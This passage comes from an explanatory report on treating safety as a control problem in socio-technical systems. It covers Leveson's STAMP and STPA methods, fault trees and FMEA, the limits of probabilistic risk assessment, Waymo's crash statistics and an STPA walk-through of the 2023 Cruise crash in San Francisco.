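# Safety as a control problem in socio-technical systems with autonomous AI components

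## What it means to treat safety as a control problem

Safety engineering tries to prevent accidents in aircraft, chemical plants, cars, hospital equipment and other technical systems. Much of its traditional practice consists of finding parts that might break and making them less likely to. Another school holds that an accident happens when nothing keeps the behaviour of the whole system within safe limits, which can occur even when every part works as its designers intended. The whole system is socio-technical, meaning that it includes the technology together with the people, organisations and rules that build, run and oversee it. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) set out this view as a general account of accidents. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calls safety a control problem, using "control" in roughly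 the sense that a thermostat controls the temperature of a room.

### The batch reactor

One of her examples comes from a chemical plant in England, where a computer ran a batch reactor, a vessel that makes one load of product at a time. The computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into a condenser that removed the heat of the reaction. Its programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every output as it was and sound an alarm.

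A computer controlling a chemical reactor received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze its outputs. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the freeze kept the flow low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents were released into the atmosphere. Leveson concludes that no component failed. The software met its requirements, and more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident.

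An earlier account, IChemE's *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, a safety newsletter of October 1981 signed by the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, reports that the low-oil signal was false, a detail Leveson leaves out. The operators responded to the alarm by looking for the cause of the low oil and found the level normal, but by then the reactor had overheated. Something in the sensor or its wiring did misreport, so "no component failures" is too strong. A better sensor would have prevented the overheating that day but would not have removed the flaw, because a true signal at the same moment would have frozen the outputs in the same way.

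Kletz also reports that the company had already done a hazard study of the plant, in which a team considers possible deviations (more flow, less flow, loss of power) and asks what each would lead to. The team had treated the computer as a black box. His remedy was to extend the study to the computer by asking exactly what it will do for each deviation and what will follow. This is a modest improvement in the use of an existing method, and the accident on its own does not show that anyone needs a new theory, although it does show what such a theory would have to explain.

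### The vocabulary

A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in a system will not accept. At the reactor, the loss was the release of chemicals. A loss need not involve injury. The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, reproduces examples from Leveson and Thomas (2018), *STPA Handbook*, that include a failed mission and dissatisfied customers as well as deaths.

A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions, a definition that also appears in slides from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). The reactor was in a hazardous state once it held fresh catalyst and its condenser had too little water. The definition assumes worst-case conditions because engineers can design the system but not everything around it. For example, a machine is in a hazardous state when its access door is open and its power is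 on. The engineer can control whether the power stays on when the door opens, but not whether somebody reaches in and gets hurt.

"The power must never be on when the door is open" is a safety constraint, a limit on behaviour that must hold to keep the system out of a hazardous state. For the reactor, Leveson gives the constraint that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow, so the software must open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, adds that nobody had told the programmers about the order of the valves, and that they apparently assumed it didn't matter. Some water was flowing on the day of the accident, so a constraint that would have prevented it has to specify enough water. Constraints can also conflict. For example, automated train doors must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform,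 but they must open anywhere in an evacuation.

A controller is any person, program or organisation that issues commands or rules to something else and receives information back. The computer was one controller at the plant and the operators were another. Feedback is the information about the actual state of a process that returns to its controller. From feedback the controller keeps up a process model, its picture of the state and behaviour of what it controls. In a person this is a mental model; in a program it may be a few stored values and some rules. (The term has nothing to do with AI models.)

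Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby: a goal, a means of affecting the process, a model of it, and a way of observing its state. The reactor's computer had the means, since it could adjust both flows, but its goals did not include providing enough cooling for the catalyst already in the vessel. Its instruction for faults was the same for every state of the plant, whether the reactor held fresh catalyst or was idle. In Leveson's judgement, accidents that arise from interactions between parts most often come from mismatches between a controller's model of the process and the real state of the process.

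### Open and closed loops

A room heater on a timer runs for an hour each morning whatever the temperature. This is open-loop control, because no information about the result comes back to change the commands. On a mild day the room gets too hot. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature, comparing it with the setting and switching the heater on or off, so it can cope with a mild day or an open window that nobody planned for. Its process model has only one or two variables, but it can still be wrong. A thermostat in direct sunlight will keep its own corner at the chosen temperature while the rest of the room goes cold, which illustrates Leveson's principle that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

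After the alarm, the instruction to freeze all outputs made the reactor's computer work like a timer, because sensor readings could no longer change the flow of water. The operators could perhaps have closed the loop again by hand, but they had gone to the gearbox in response to the alarm.

A closed control loop can still fail because feedback takes time. A valve may respond late to a command, the process may respond slowly to the valve, and the sensors may take readings only at intervals. A controller that waits to see the temperature rise may then act too late. It needs a process model good enough to predict when action will be necessary, and Leveson allows that some delays call for an open-loop strategy. Her rule for the reactor somewhat resembles one, because the software opens the water valve first, before there is any heat to measure.

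### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a part will meet its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of losses. Engineers can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but not its safety. Leveson argues that statements about the "safety of the valve" are meaningless without information about the plant around it. In a chemical reactor, for example, a valve that sticks shut on the catalyst line prevents the reaction from starting, while the same failure on the water line lets the reactor overheat.

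Leveson concedes in a footnote to the book that the contrast between reliability and safety is slightly oversimplified, since heat or magnetic interference can also change a part's reliability. An engineer can still specify those conditions and measure the part's reliability in isolation, but can't measure its safety without knowing what it is connected to.

A system can be reliable or safe without being both. A chemical plant can make its product on schedule for years while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood. An operator who ignores a written procedure is unreliable, but sometimes prevents an accident that the procedure would have caused. Making a component more reliable can even reduce safety. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but it ruptures at a higher pressure and may do more damage.

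Leveson judges failure against the specification, so a part that does what a bad specification requires has not failed. On that definition, an accident caused by a missing requirement is not a component failure. An engineer who calls a defective specification a design failure can describe the reactor accident in the older language without contradiction. But that engineer still has to find the missing requirement, and inspecting the valves one at a time will not reveal it, because it concerns how the two flows relate to each other.

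Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to a whole system and cannot be stated in terms of the parts taken separately. She compares it to the shape of an apple, which can eventually be explained by the cells but has no meaning in a description of single cells. Test certificates for individual parts therefore do not establish that a plant is safe, and designers have to limit what the parts may do in combination.

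Writers in this field also call safety "static" or "dynamic". On a static view, a design is safe once engineers get it right, and it stays safe as long as the parts do not wear out. On a dynamic view, someone has to keep the system safe as it and its surroundings change. The change may take only minutes. Frozen outputs might well have done no harm an hour earlier at the reactor, and Kletz notes in the IChemE newsletter that the right response to a fault during start-up may be wrong later in the batch. The change may also take years. Engineers designed the first programmable pacemakers on the assumption that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor set the device. Leveson notes that when doctors began to implant pacemakers in children, the hazard analysis no longer held, even for an unchanged pacemaker. Working practices change too, and pressure from cost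 and workload often pushes them toward the edge of what is safe.

### What an autonomous component changes

An autonomous component is a part of a system that chooses actions without a person approving each one. The reactor's computer was a simple example. The crash of Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, at Warsaw shows more clearly what such a component takes over. John Thomas, Leveson's co-author on the handbook, uses it as a teaching case. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway by turning the engines' thrust forward. Because they must not open in the air, the A320's software held them shut until it detected signs of a landing: 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear strut, and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. At Warsaw the aircraft touched down in a crosswind, one side first, and its wheels slid on the water on the runway. The software kept the reversers shut until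 nine seconds after touchdown, and the pilots could not override it. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, crashed and caught fire.

Thomas points out that the software worked exactly as its designers intended. The decision about when to reverse the engines had moved from the pilots to a program, and it depended on the program's process model, in which the aircraft had not yet landed. The constraint behind the design was sensible because it protected against reversers opening in flight, but it also helped to cause a different hazard.

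Anyone can at least write the Warsaw rule in one sentence and ask, before the first flight, what it will do on a wet runway. Kletz assumed in 1981 that such a check would always be possible, and ended his item on the reactor with the reminder that "a computer can do only what you tell it to do". Thirty years later Leveson was less confident. She argued that physical materials limit how complicated a machine can get but software has no such limit, so engineers can easily build programs whose behaviour they cannot determine for all conditions.

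She was writing about software in general. The difficulty is worse with a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. If an engineer follows Kletz's advice and asks what the computer will do for every deviation, its makers may not be able to answer. There is also no obvious line of code in which to put "water before catalyst", so engineers have to train the constraint into the component or enforce it from outside. AI safety researchers have still taken an interest in Leveson's work. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in that field, recommended her book but noted that it deals mainly with mechanical systems, so applying it to AI takes an argument that the book does not supply.

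### Four positions

Four schools of thought disagree about how to keep such systems safe. The oldest builds reliable parts, backs up the ones that may fail, and uses measured failure rates to estimate how often failures will combine into an accident, with tools such as the fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes. Leveson's school wants to control the whole system, from valve to regulator, using an accident model called STAMP and a hazard analysis method called STPA. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) still maintains that the older tools rest on assumptions about causes that are "no longer complete". The third school, which Erik Hollnagel labelled Safety-II, relies on adaptive capacity, the ability of people and organisations to adjust to situations that no designer foresaw. Leveson (2020) disputes this position in *Safety III*.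 The fourth tries to prove mathematically that a controller will never let a system leave its safe set, the states from which it can still avoid a hazard.

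## The case for safe components and measured failure rates

An engineer can specify exactly what a valve must do, test hundreds of copies until they break, and give the results to an independent inspector, but she cannot do the same with a whole chemical plant. Every plant that uses the valve adds to its record, and a competitor's valve can replace it if it passes the same tests. The oldest of the four schools focuses on parts because they are the easiest source of evidence that an outsider can check.

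Failure rates also let a regulator compare designs that have little in common. In 1970 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote failure probabilities into its rules for airliners. Its guidance accepts a catastrophic failure only if engineers expect it no more than about once in a billion flight hours. One manufacturer may meet that target with three hydraulic systems and another with two that are more reliable, and the FAA does not have to decide which design is better. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied the same kind of calculation to reactors in 1975. Even Leveson grants that accident models built on chains of failures work well for physical components and relatively simple systems.

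### Working forward and backward from a failure

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from the part to the system. Imagine a car that brakes by itself for pedestrians, with two sensors to detect them and one brake unit. The team lists every part and writes down each way it could fail. For each failure it asks what would happen to the car, then rates the severity of the effect, how often the failure is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to detect in time. Many teams use scales from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings to decide what to fix first. With invented ratings, part of the table might look like this:

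| Part | Failure | Effect on the car | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Reports nothing | The other sensor carries on alone | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| Sensor | Reports a pedestrian who is not there | Hard braking in traffic | 7 | 4 | 5 | 140 |
| Brake unit | Applies no pressure | Car hits the pedestrian | 10 | 1 | 4 | 40 |

Filling in the table makes someone think about every part, and doing so revealed false alarms as well as missed pedestrians. But the ratings are only rankings, so multiplying them can place a pedestrian's death below a rear-end collision. Careful teams therefore deal with the most severe effects first, whatever the product of their ratings. A more serious weakness is that each row assumes everything else is working. The first row, for example, is reassuring only because it assumes the other sensor still works.

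Fault tree analysis (FTA) can handle combinations of failures. H. A. Watson developed it at Bell Laboratories in 1962 to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with one event to avoid and asks what could directly cause it. An OR gate joins causes that would each be enough alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must all happen together. The analyst repeats the question for each cause until she reaches events she has failure data for. She then looks for the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the event at the top of the tree.

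For the imaginary car, the top event is that it fails to brake for a pedestrian at some point during a trip. This happens if the brake unit fails OR if sensor A AND sensor B both fail, so the minimal cut sets are the brake unit on its own and the two sensors together. Suppose the brake unit fails on one trip in 100,000 and each sensor on one trip in 1,000. Probabilities multiply at an AND gate when the failures are independent, and for rare events they very nearly add at an OR gate:

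- Both sensors: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001
- Whole car: 0.00001 + 0.000001 = 0.000011

The brake unit accounts for about 90% of the total, so a manufacturer with money for one improvement should spend it there. A regulator can see the reason for that choice from the same figure.

### Backups that fail together

The multiplication is valid only if the failure of one sensor makes the failure of the other no more likely. Often it does. One power supply may feed both, or one technician may fit both the wrong way round. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a simple way to allow for it is to estimate the fraction of failures that would take out both sensors at once. Suppose it is 5%:

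- Shared causes: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- Separate causes: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009
- Both sensors: about 0.000051

That is roughly fifty times the earlier figure. The estimate for the whole car rises to about 0.000061, and the sensors now account for more than four-fifths of it, so the advice to spend the money on the brakes was wrong. A third sensor would hardly help if the same causes disabled it too.

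Software makes the problem worse because copies of a program contain the same mistakes. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, the main and backup guidance units ran the same software and shut down for the same reason. Leveson lists the loss of the rocket among accidents in which overconfidence in redundancy played an important part. Writing two different programs is a partial remedy, but it requires a third program to manage them. Leveson describes a NASA experimental aircraft that used two versions of its control software. Every software problem found in its flight tests came from the part that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

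The same doubt applies to two learned components that detect pedestrians. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 on a test set. If both learned from the same images, they may well miss the same people, such as someone carrying a large sheet of plywood that hides the body. In the worst case they share every miss, and the pair is no better than either model alone. The two separate scores don't measure this overlap, so the developer has to run both models on the same scenes and count the joint misses.

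Counting joint misses is informative, but it takes a lot of data. If 5% of misses are shared, a joint miss should occur about once in 20,000 pedestrians. To support the one-in-a-million rate expected from independent failures with 95% confidence, the developer would need about three million varied examples with no joint misses. Using different training data, or a radar alongside a camera, gives better grounds for expecting separate failures, though heavy rain can still degrade both sensors.

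### One crash, seven causes

A fault tree contains only the events that an analyst thinks of and decides to include. Leveson uses a 1995 crash to show how much freedom this leaves the analyst. An American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, and its pilots asked for clearance to fly an approach that used a radio beacon called Rozo. One of them then typed R into the flight management system, a navigation computer. The approach chart identified Rozo as R, but in the computer R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. To select Rozo, the pilot had to type all four letters. The aircraft turned toward the mountains and crashed.

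Nobody disputes the two events, the request and the keystroke. Leveson lists seven ways to explain how one led to the other:

- The captain entered the beacon without the normal check by the other pilot.
- The pilot carried out the turn without checking its effect on the flight path.
- The chart and the computer used different identifiers for Rozo.
- The computer gave no warning that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest one with that identifier.
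- American Airlines had not warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers or trained them properly in the computer's logic.
- Jeppesen-Sanderson, which supplied both the charts and the navigation data, had not told airlines how the two differed.
- No worldwide standard set criteria for the suppliers of such data.

She argues that, by formal logic, each of these fully explains the sequence, so the choice among them may depend more on the investigator than on the accident. The choice also determines the remedy. An airline that blames the missing cross-check will retrain its crews and leave the two identifiers as they are.

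A defender of fault trees can answer that nobody has to choose, because the tree can put several of the seven conditions under an AND gate. The turn needed both a confusing identifier and a crew that failed to catch the error. This answer is fair for the diagram but much weaker for the arithmetic. The absence of an international standard was present on every flight, so it is not a random event with a failure rate. It also made several of the other conditions more likely at the same time, which is the common-cause problem again.

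### The dispute over probability

Probabilistic risk assessment combines fault trees and similar tools to estimate how often a whole plant will have an accident. In her lecture slides *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson calls its results unreliable. She reports that they varied by three to four orders of magnitude in each of two scientific evaluations, one from the 1980s and one from 2002. With that much variation, one team might expect an accident once in a century and another once in 100,000 years, or even once in a million.

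The slides do not identify the evaluations, which are probably two European exercises, both involving the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which separate teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. A spread of that size is plausible. In the braking example, one assumption about shared causes changed the figure for the sensors by a factor of fifty. If two teams disagreed that strongly about two such assumptions, and the effects multiplied, their answers would differ by a factor of 2,500.

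Risk analysts usually reply that putting a number on a risk doesn't create the uncertainty. A committee that calls a plant "acceptably safe" makes the same guesses about shared causes of failure and human error as an analyst who calculates a failure rate, but it leaves them unstated, so nobody can challenge them. A good assessment gives a range, states its assumptions, and goes to the regulator alongside other engineering evidence. Analysts also put more weight on comparisons than on absolute figures, because a team assessing two designs will make many of the same errors about both.

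Most of this is right, but the comparisons are less robust than they appear in the reply. The assumption about shared causes also changed which part of the car looked most dangerous. The estimates are still useful for finding out which assumptions matter, but they are a poor basis for a pass mark because a plant could pass or fail depending on which team did the calculations.

Leveson also says that every accident she has seen had a risk assessment showing that it could not happen. Her sample consists of accidents, so it leaves out plants that had similar assessments and are still running. An organisation can also reject a risk estimate because it is too pessimistic. Early in the Apollo programme, an analysis gave such a low chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them safely that NASA largely gave up such calculations until after the loss of the Challenger space shuttle in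 1986. Six of the seven attempted landings succeeded, and all the astronauts on those missions came home. NASA had some reason to distrust that estimate, but this did not justify giving up such calculations.

### Component testing for AI

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers score an AI model. It is roughly equivalent to a test bench for a valve, in that other people can repeat the test and compare products. Before a release, developers also evaluate particular behaviours, such as whether a model will help with a dangerous request or break into a computer. These tests are the AI industry's version of component safety. Their results apply to the model under test conditions, and it may behave differently once a company connects it to tools, other programs and people.

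The car industry has gone further in writing such tests into standards. ISO 26262, its main functional-safety standard, requires engineers to grade each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could still control the car. The grade determines how rigorous development and testing must be. The standard covers malfunctions, but a camera that mistakes a white lorry for the sky may not be malfunctioning. Engineers in the component tradition have therefore accepted part of Leveson's complaint. The industry added ISO 21448 for hazards in systems that work as designed, and in 2024 it published ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles.

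For example, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tests every new combination of software and hardware against acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operation as a service. It then sets out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to run without a human driver. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and substituted its software for the people involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these tests on its own product, and a simulation includes only what its builders put into it, so the obvious check is to count crashes on real roads.

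### How many miles are enough

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how much driving such a check would take. Their benchmark was the US death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. If F is the same for every mile and the miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without a death is:

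(1 − F)ⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than the benchmark, a company needs a run so long that cars with the benchmark rate would manage it only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

With F = 0.0000000109, the numerator is about −2.996 and the denominator is almost exactly −F, so n is 2.996 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

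This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which at the benchmark rate means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same fleet. If the cars were safer than the benchmark, the estimate would take even longer. Less severe outcomes are much easier to study because they are more common. Police reports record about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires fewer than four million miles without an injury.

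Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe through test driving alone before selling them. That still holds, but the required mileage is now within reach. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the distance they calculated, and most of those miles came while it was already running a taxi service.

### What the driverless-taxi record can show

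*L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and reports that the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. According to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Infobae, 2026), a person driving a Tesla caused the San Francisco crash in January 2025. An empty Waymo was among the vehicles hit.

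The crashes in San Francisco and Arizona fall within the 271.3 million miles. If both deaths count against Waymo, the requirement rises from 275 million miles to about 580 million. It is unclear whether they should count. The national rate counts each death once and divides by the miles of all vehicles, so attributing a whole death to one of several cars in a pile-up makes that car look worse than the average. Leaving out every crash that was someone else's fault makes the car look better, unless the human figures leave them out as well. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, lists fault-based counts among the baselines that can mislead.

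In any case, there are too few deaths to conclude much. The benchmark rate implies about three over that distance. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on fatalities.

The evidence is much stronger for injuries. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than human drivers in the same areas. By its own benchmark, human drivers would have had about 58 of these serious crashes, while its cars had about three, counting crashes regardless of fault. In Los Angeles, its cars had none in 67 million miles, and it estimates that human drivers would have had 11. If the cars were no safer than human drivers, that result would occur by chance about once in 60,000 times.

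These are the company's figures, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Driverless-car companies must report many minor crashes that human drivers would usually not report, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes across all the companies, 22% met this standard, including 64 involving Waymo's driverless cars. Smart Cities Dive gives Waymo's rate as 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

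Raw counts can mislead in the other direction. The Los Angeles Times found 219 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 the year before, but the fleet was growing quickly. Of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was standing still. The newspaper reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall may be due to a 2025 change in the federal reporting rules, which IIHS notes excluded many minor incidents.

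The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, in cities with almost no snow. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers. Waymo would also like to compare itself with sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the result cannot be extended to the rest of the industry. Within these limits, the figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than average human drivers would have.

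### Why an update weakens the evidence

The RAND formula assumes that F stays the same from the first mile to the last. Valves from the same production line come close to meeting that condition, but driving software changes with every update. Updates are usually meant to make the car safer, but strictly speaking each one restarts the count of miles. A company driving five million miles a week would have to leave its software unchanged for more than a year to collect 275 million. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, explaining that smaller samples would have less statistical power, and relies on its safety case to show that each new release is safe. The old miles then support the new software only if there is an engineering argument that the change did no harm.

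Waymo's school bus violations show how such an argument can go wrong. Its driverless cars had been passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and in December 2025 the company announced a recall to update the cars' software. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, later opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations it knew of came after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. In Austin, the school district had recorded a Waymo car that stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the road.

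Freeway construction sites caused similar trouble. Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. After further incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways, Waymo stopped using freeways across the country, and it issued another recall before it had a remedy ready, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company said nobody had reported a collision or an injury in a closed lane. The cars had repeatedly entered a hazardous state that the crash statistics would not have shown even if they had included freeways.

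## The case for controlling the whole system

Waymo's trouble with school buses involved the company's engineers, a school district and NHTSA as well as the driving software. A test of the software includes none of the other three, although each affects whether a child can cross the road safely. Leveson's approach puts them in the same model as the car. Much of the organisational side of that model comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory.

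### From legislators to the hazardous process

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, arranged the people who affect safety into levels. Government is at the top, followed by regulators and industry associations, the company, its managers and its staff. The work and its hazardous process are at the bottom.

In the case of a ferry line, for example, legislators pass a law on ship safety. A marine regulator turns the law into loading limits, and the company writes a policy for staying within them. Managers plan the sailings and the crew loads the ship. Each level adds details that the level above could not know. Information travels back up through the crew's logs, incident reports, accident analyses and eventually public opinion.

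The levels also respond at different speeds. Rasmussen observed that technology was changing much faster than management, and that legislation lagged further behind. These lags are delays in the control loop, and a long delay can leave a regulator enforcing rules for equipment that the industry no longer uses.

Rasmussen had first tried to build his model from the bottom up. His group began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants. Accident records then led them to study operators' displays, the people who prepared the operators' work, managers, and finally lawmakers. At each stage they borrowed models from another discipline, such as psychology, management science or law. These models helped them design tools for individual workers and managers, but did not together explain the whole system. Improvements to one part often had no effect because people adapted in ways nobody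 had predicted.

Suppose a manufacturer fits its cars with better brakes, and tests confirm that the cars stop in a shorter distance. If drivers respond by following the car in front more closely, the roads may be no safer. An analyst who models only the brakes cannot predict this. An analyst who works from the top down starts with the gap between cars, asks what keeps it large enough, and only then looks at the brakes, the driver and the speed limit.

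Rasmussen's example from industry is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. He traced the accident to decisions about the design of the ship and the harbour, the cargo, the number of passengers, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. Different people made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money or effort in one area. Together, the decisions made the ship less stable and changed how the crew docked it. An investigator could describe the combination on one page afterwards, but people in any one department would have found it very hard to see. Rasmussen also thought that commercial pressure steadily pushes such decisions toward the limit of what is safe.

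Rasmussen thought that rules handed down from the top could work in a stable society but not in one that was changing quickly, so he was not arguing for more of them. The people who write a rule cannot foresee every local condition, so in practice nobody follows rules to the letter. He pointed out that civil servants have staged strikes by doing exactly what their rules require.

### What Leveson added

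Rasmussen still drew the ferry accident as a tree of events. The basic concept in STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is instead the safety constraint, and an accident happens when the control structure fails to enforce one. The control structure consists of all the controllers, what each one controls, and the commands and feedback between them.

Leveson uses the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, to show why events are a poor starting point. A worker washing out pipes had left out a slip disk, a plate that should have stopped the water from going further. By then the plant had lost its refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut its workforce. Leveson argues that something else would have set off an accident if the disk had been in place. Nobody can test that claim, although a similar leak the year before supports it. Her practical point, which is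 easier to accept, is that adding the disk to a checklist blocks one route to a leak, while a constraint that the chemical must stay cold whenever it is in the tanks gives some protection whatever starts the reaction.

Leveson also analyzed the technical design in terms of control. A valve controller and a government ministry both issue commands, receive feedback and rely on a model of what they control. An analyst can therefore put them in one diagram and trace a constraint from a law, through a company's procedures, to a software requirement.

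She also added a hierarchy for development beside the one for operation. Development has its own managers, standards and regulators, and many of the constraints that operators depend on come from decisions that designers made years earlier. Designers need to tell operators which assumptions the safety of the design rests on, and operators need to report when an assumption stops being true. For example, when doctors began to implant programmable pacemakers in children, this change in operation invalidated the developers' hazard analysis.

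STAMP also changes what "risk" means. The older approach combines the probability of a failure with its severity. For Leveson, risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints. This lets an analyst assess a management rule or a software requirement, neither of which has a meaningful failure rate. However, a regulator can no longer compare two designs by their risk numbers, and people can disagree about whether a control is strong enough. Leveson presents her model as an extension of the older one, so a broken valve still counts as a cause.

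### What every controller needs

The four conditions for control that Leveson took from Ashby apply at every level of the structure. A state agency that licenses driverless taxis, for example, needs:

- A goal, such as keeping cars off the road if they endanger people.
- A means of acting, such as the power to suspend a company's permit.
- A model of the process, which here means an understanding of how the cars behave and how the company runs them.
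- A way to observe the process, through inspections, crash reports and video.

Losing any one of these can be enough to lose control. An agency that can suspend permits but receives no reliable crash reports is much like the heater on a timer.

STAMP classifies the causes of accidents by where the control loop broke down. Leveson has three main classes:

- The controller's commands do not enforce the constraint. Perhaps nobody identified the hazard, the rules for choosing a command are wrong, or the process model does not match reality. Two controllers may also give conflicting commands, or each may leave the job to the other.
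- The controller gives the right command but the process does not carry it out properly. A message may get lost, a valve may stick, or the brakes may respond too slowly.
- Feedback is missing, wrong or late. The designers may never have provided it, a sensor may give a false reading, or someone may leave an important fact out of a report.

The batch reactor belongs mainly in the first class, because its rule for faults did not depend on what was in the vessel. Broken parts mostly belong in the other two, so an analyst using STAMP should still find the failures that a fault tree would contain. The classes are broad enough to fit almost any accident, so a good fit is not evidence for the theory. They are more useful as a list of places to look for causes.

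### A crash in San Francisco

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns the accident model into a procedure. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas divides it into four steps: defining the losses and hazards, modeling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, and writing loss scenarios that explain how those actions could occur. Engineers can start before they have a detailed design because STPA considers individual parts last, whereas FMEA begins with a list of them. Leveson considers this a major advantage, since changing a requirement late in a project is extremely expensive.

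A driverless-taxi crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 can illustrate all four steps. The analysis is original to this report and based on published accounts of the crash. It benefits from hindsight, which makes it much easier to pick the right hazard.

The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The fullest account is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Just before 9:30 p.m., the empty taxi was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars drove toward a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, where a woman was crossing against the signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. It hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the path of the taxi, and the Nissan's driver fled.

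The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She was seriously injured.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in these documents and draws safety lessons, a task the investigators had treated as outside their job. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that the company's reports show it in the best possible light. Cruise released them while trying to regain its regulators' trust, and Exponent's analysis has many redactions.

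### Losses and hazards

The main loss to prevent is the death or injury of anyone in or near the car. Cruise would have added the loss of its permits. STPA then asks for the hazards, stated as conditions of the whole system with no mention of causes. Four of them matter here:

- The car is too close to a person to stop in time.
- The car is moving while a person is underneath it.
- The car is standing in a lane where other vehicles may hit it or emergency vehicles need to pass.
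- The fleet is driving with a dangerous behaviour that nobody has corrected.

"The lidar does not detect a pedestrian" would not belong on this list, because it is one possible cause of a hazard. (Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.) The second hazard covers a blocked lidar, a map error and a remote operator's mistake without the analyst having to think of any of them yet.

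The analyst restates each hazard as a constraint that forbids it. The car must not move while a person is underneath it, and it must not remain in a live traffic lane. After some collisions a car cannot satisfy both constraints, so its designers have to decide which takes priority.

### The control structure

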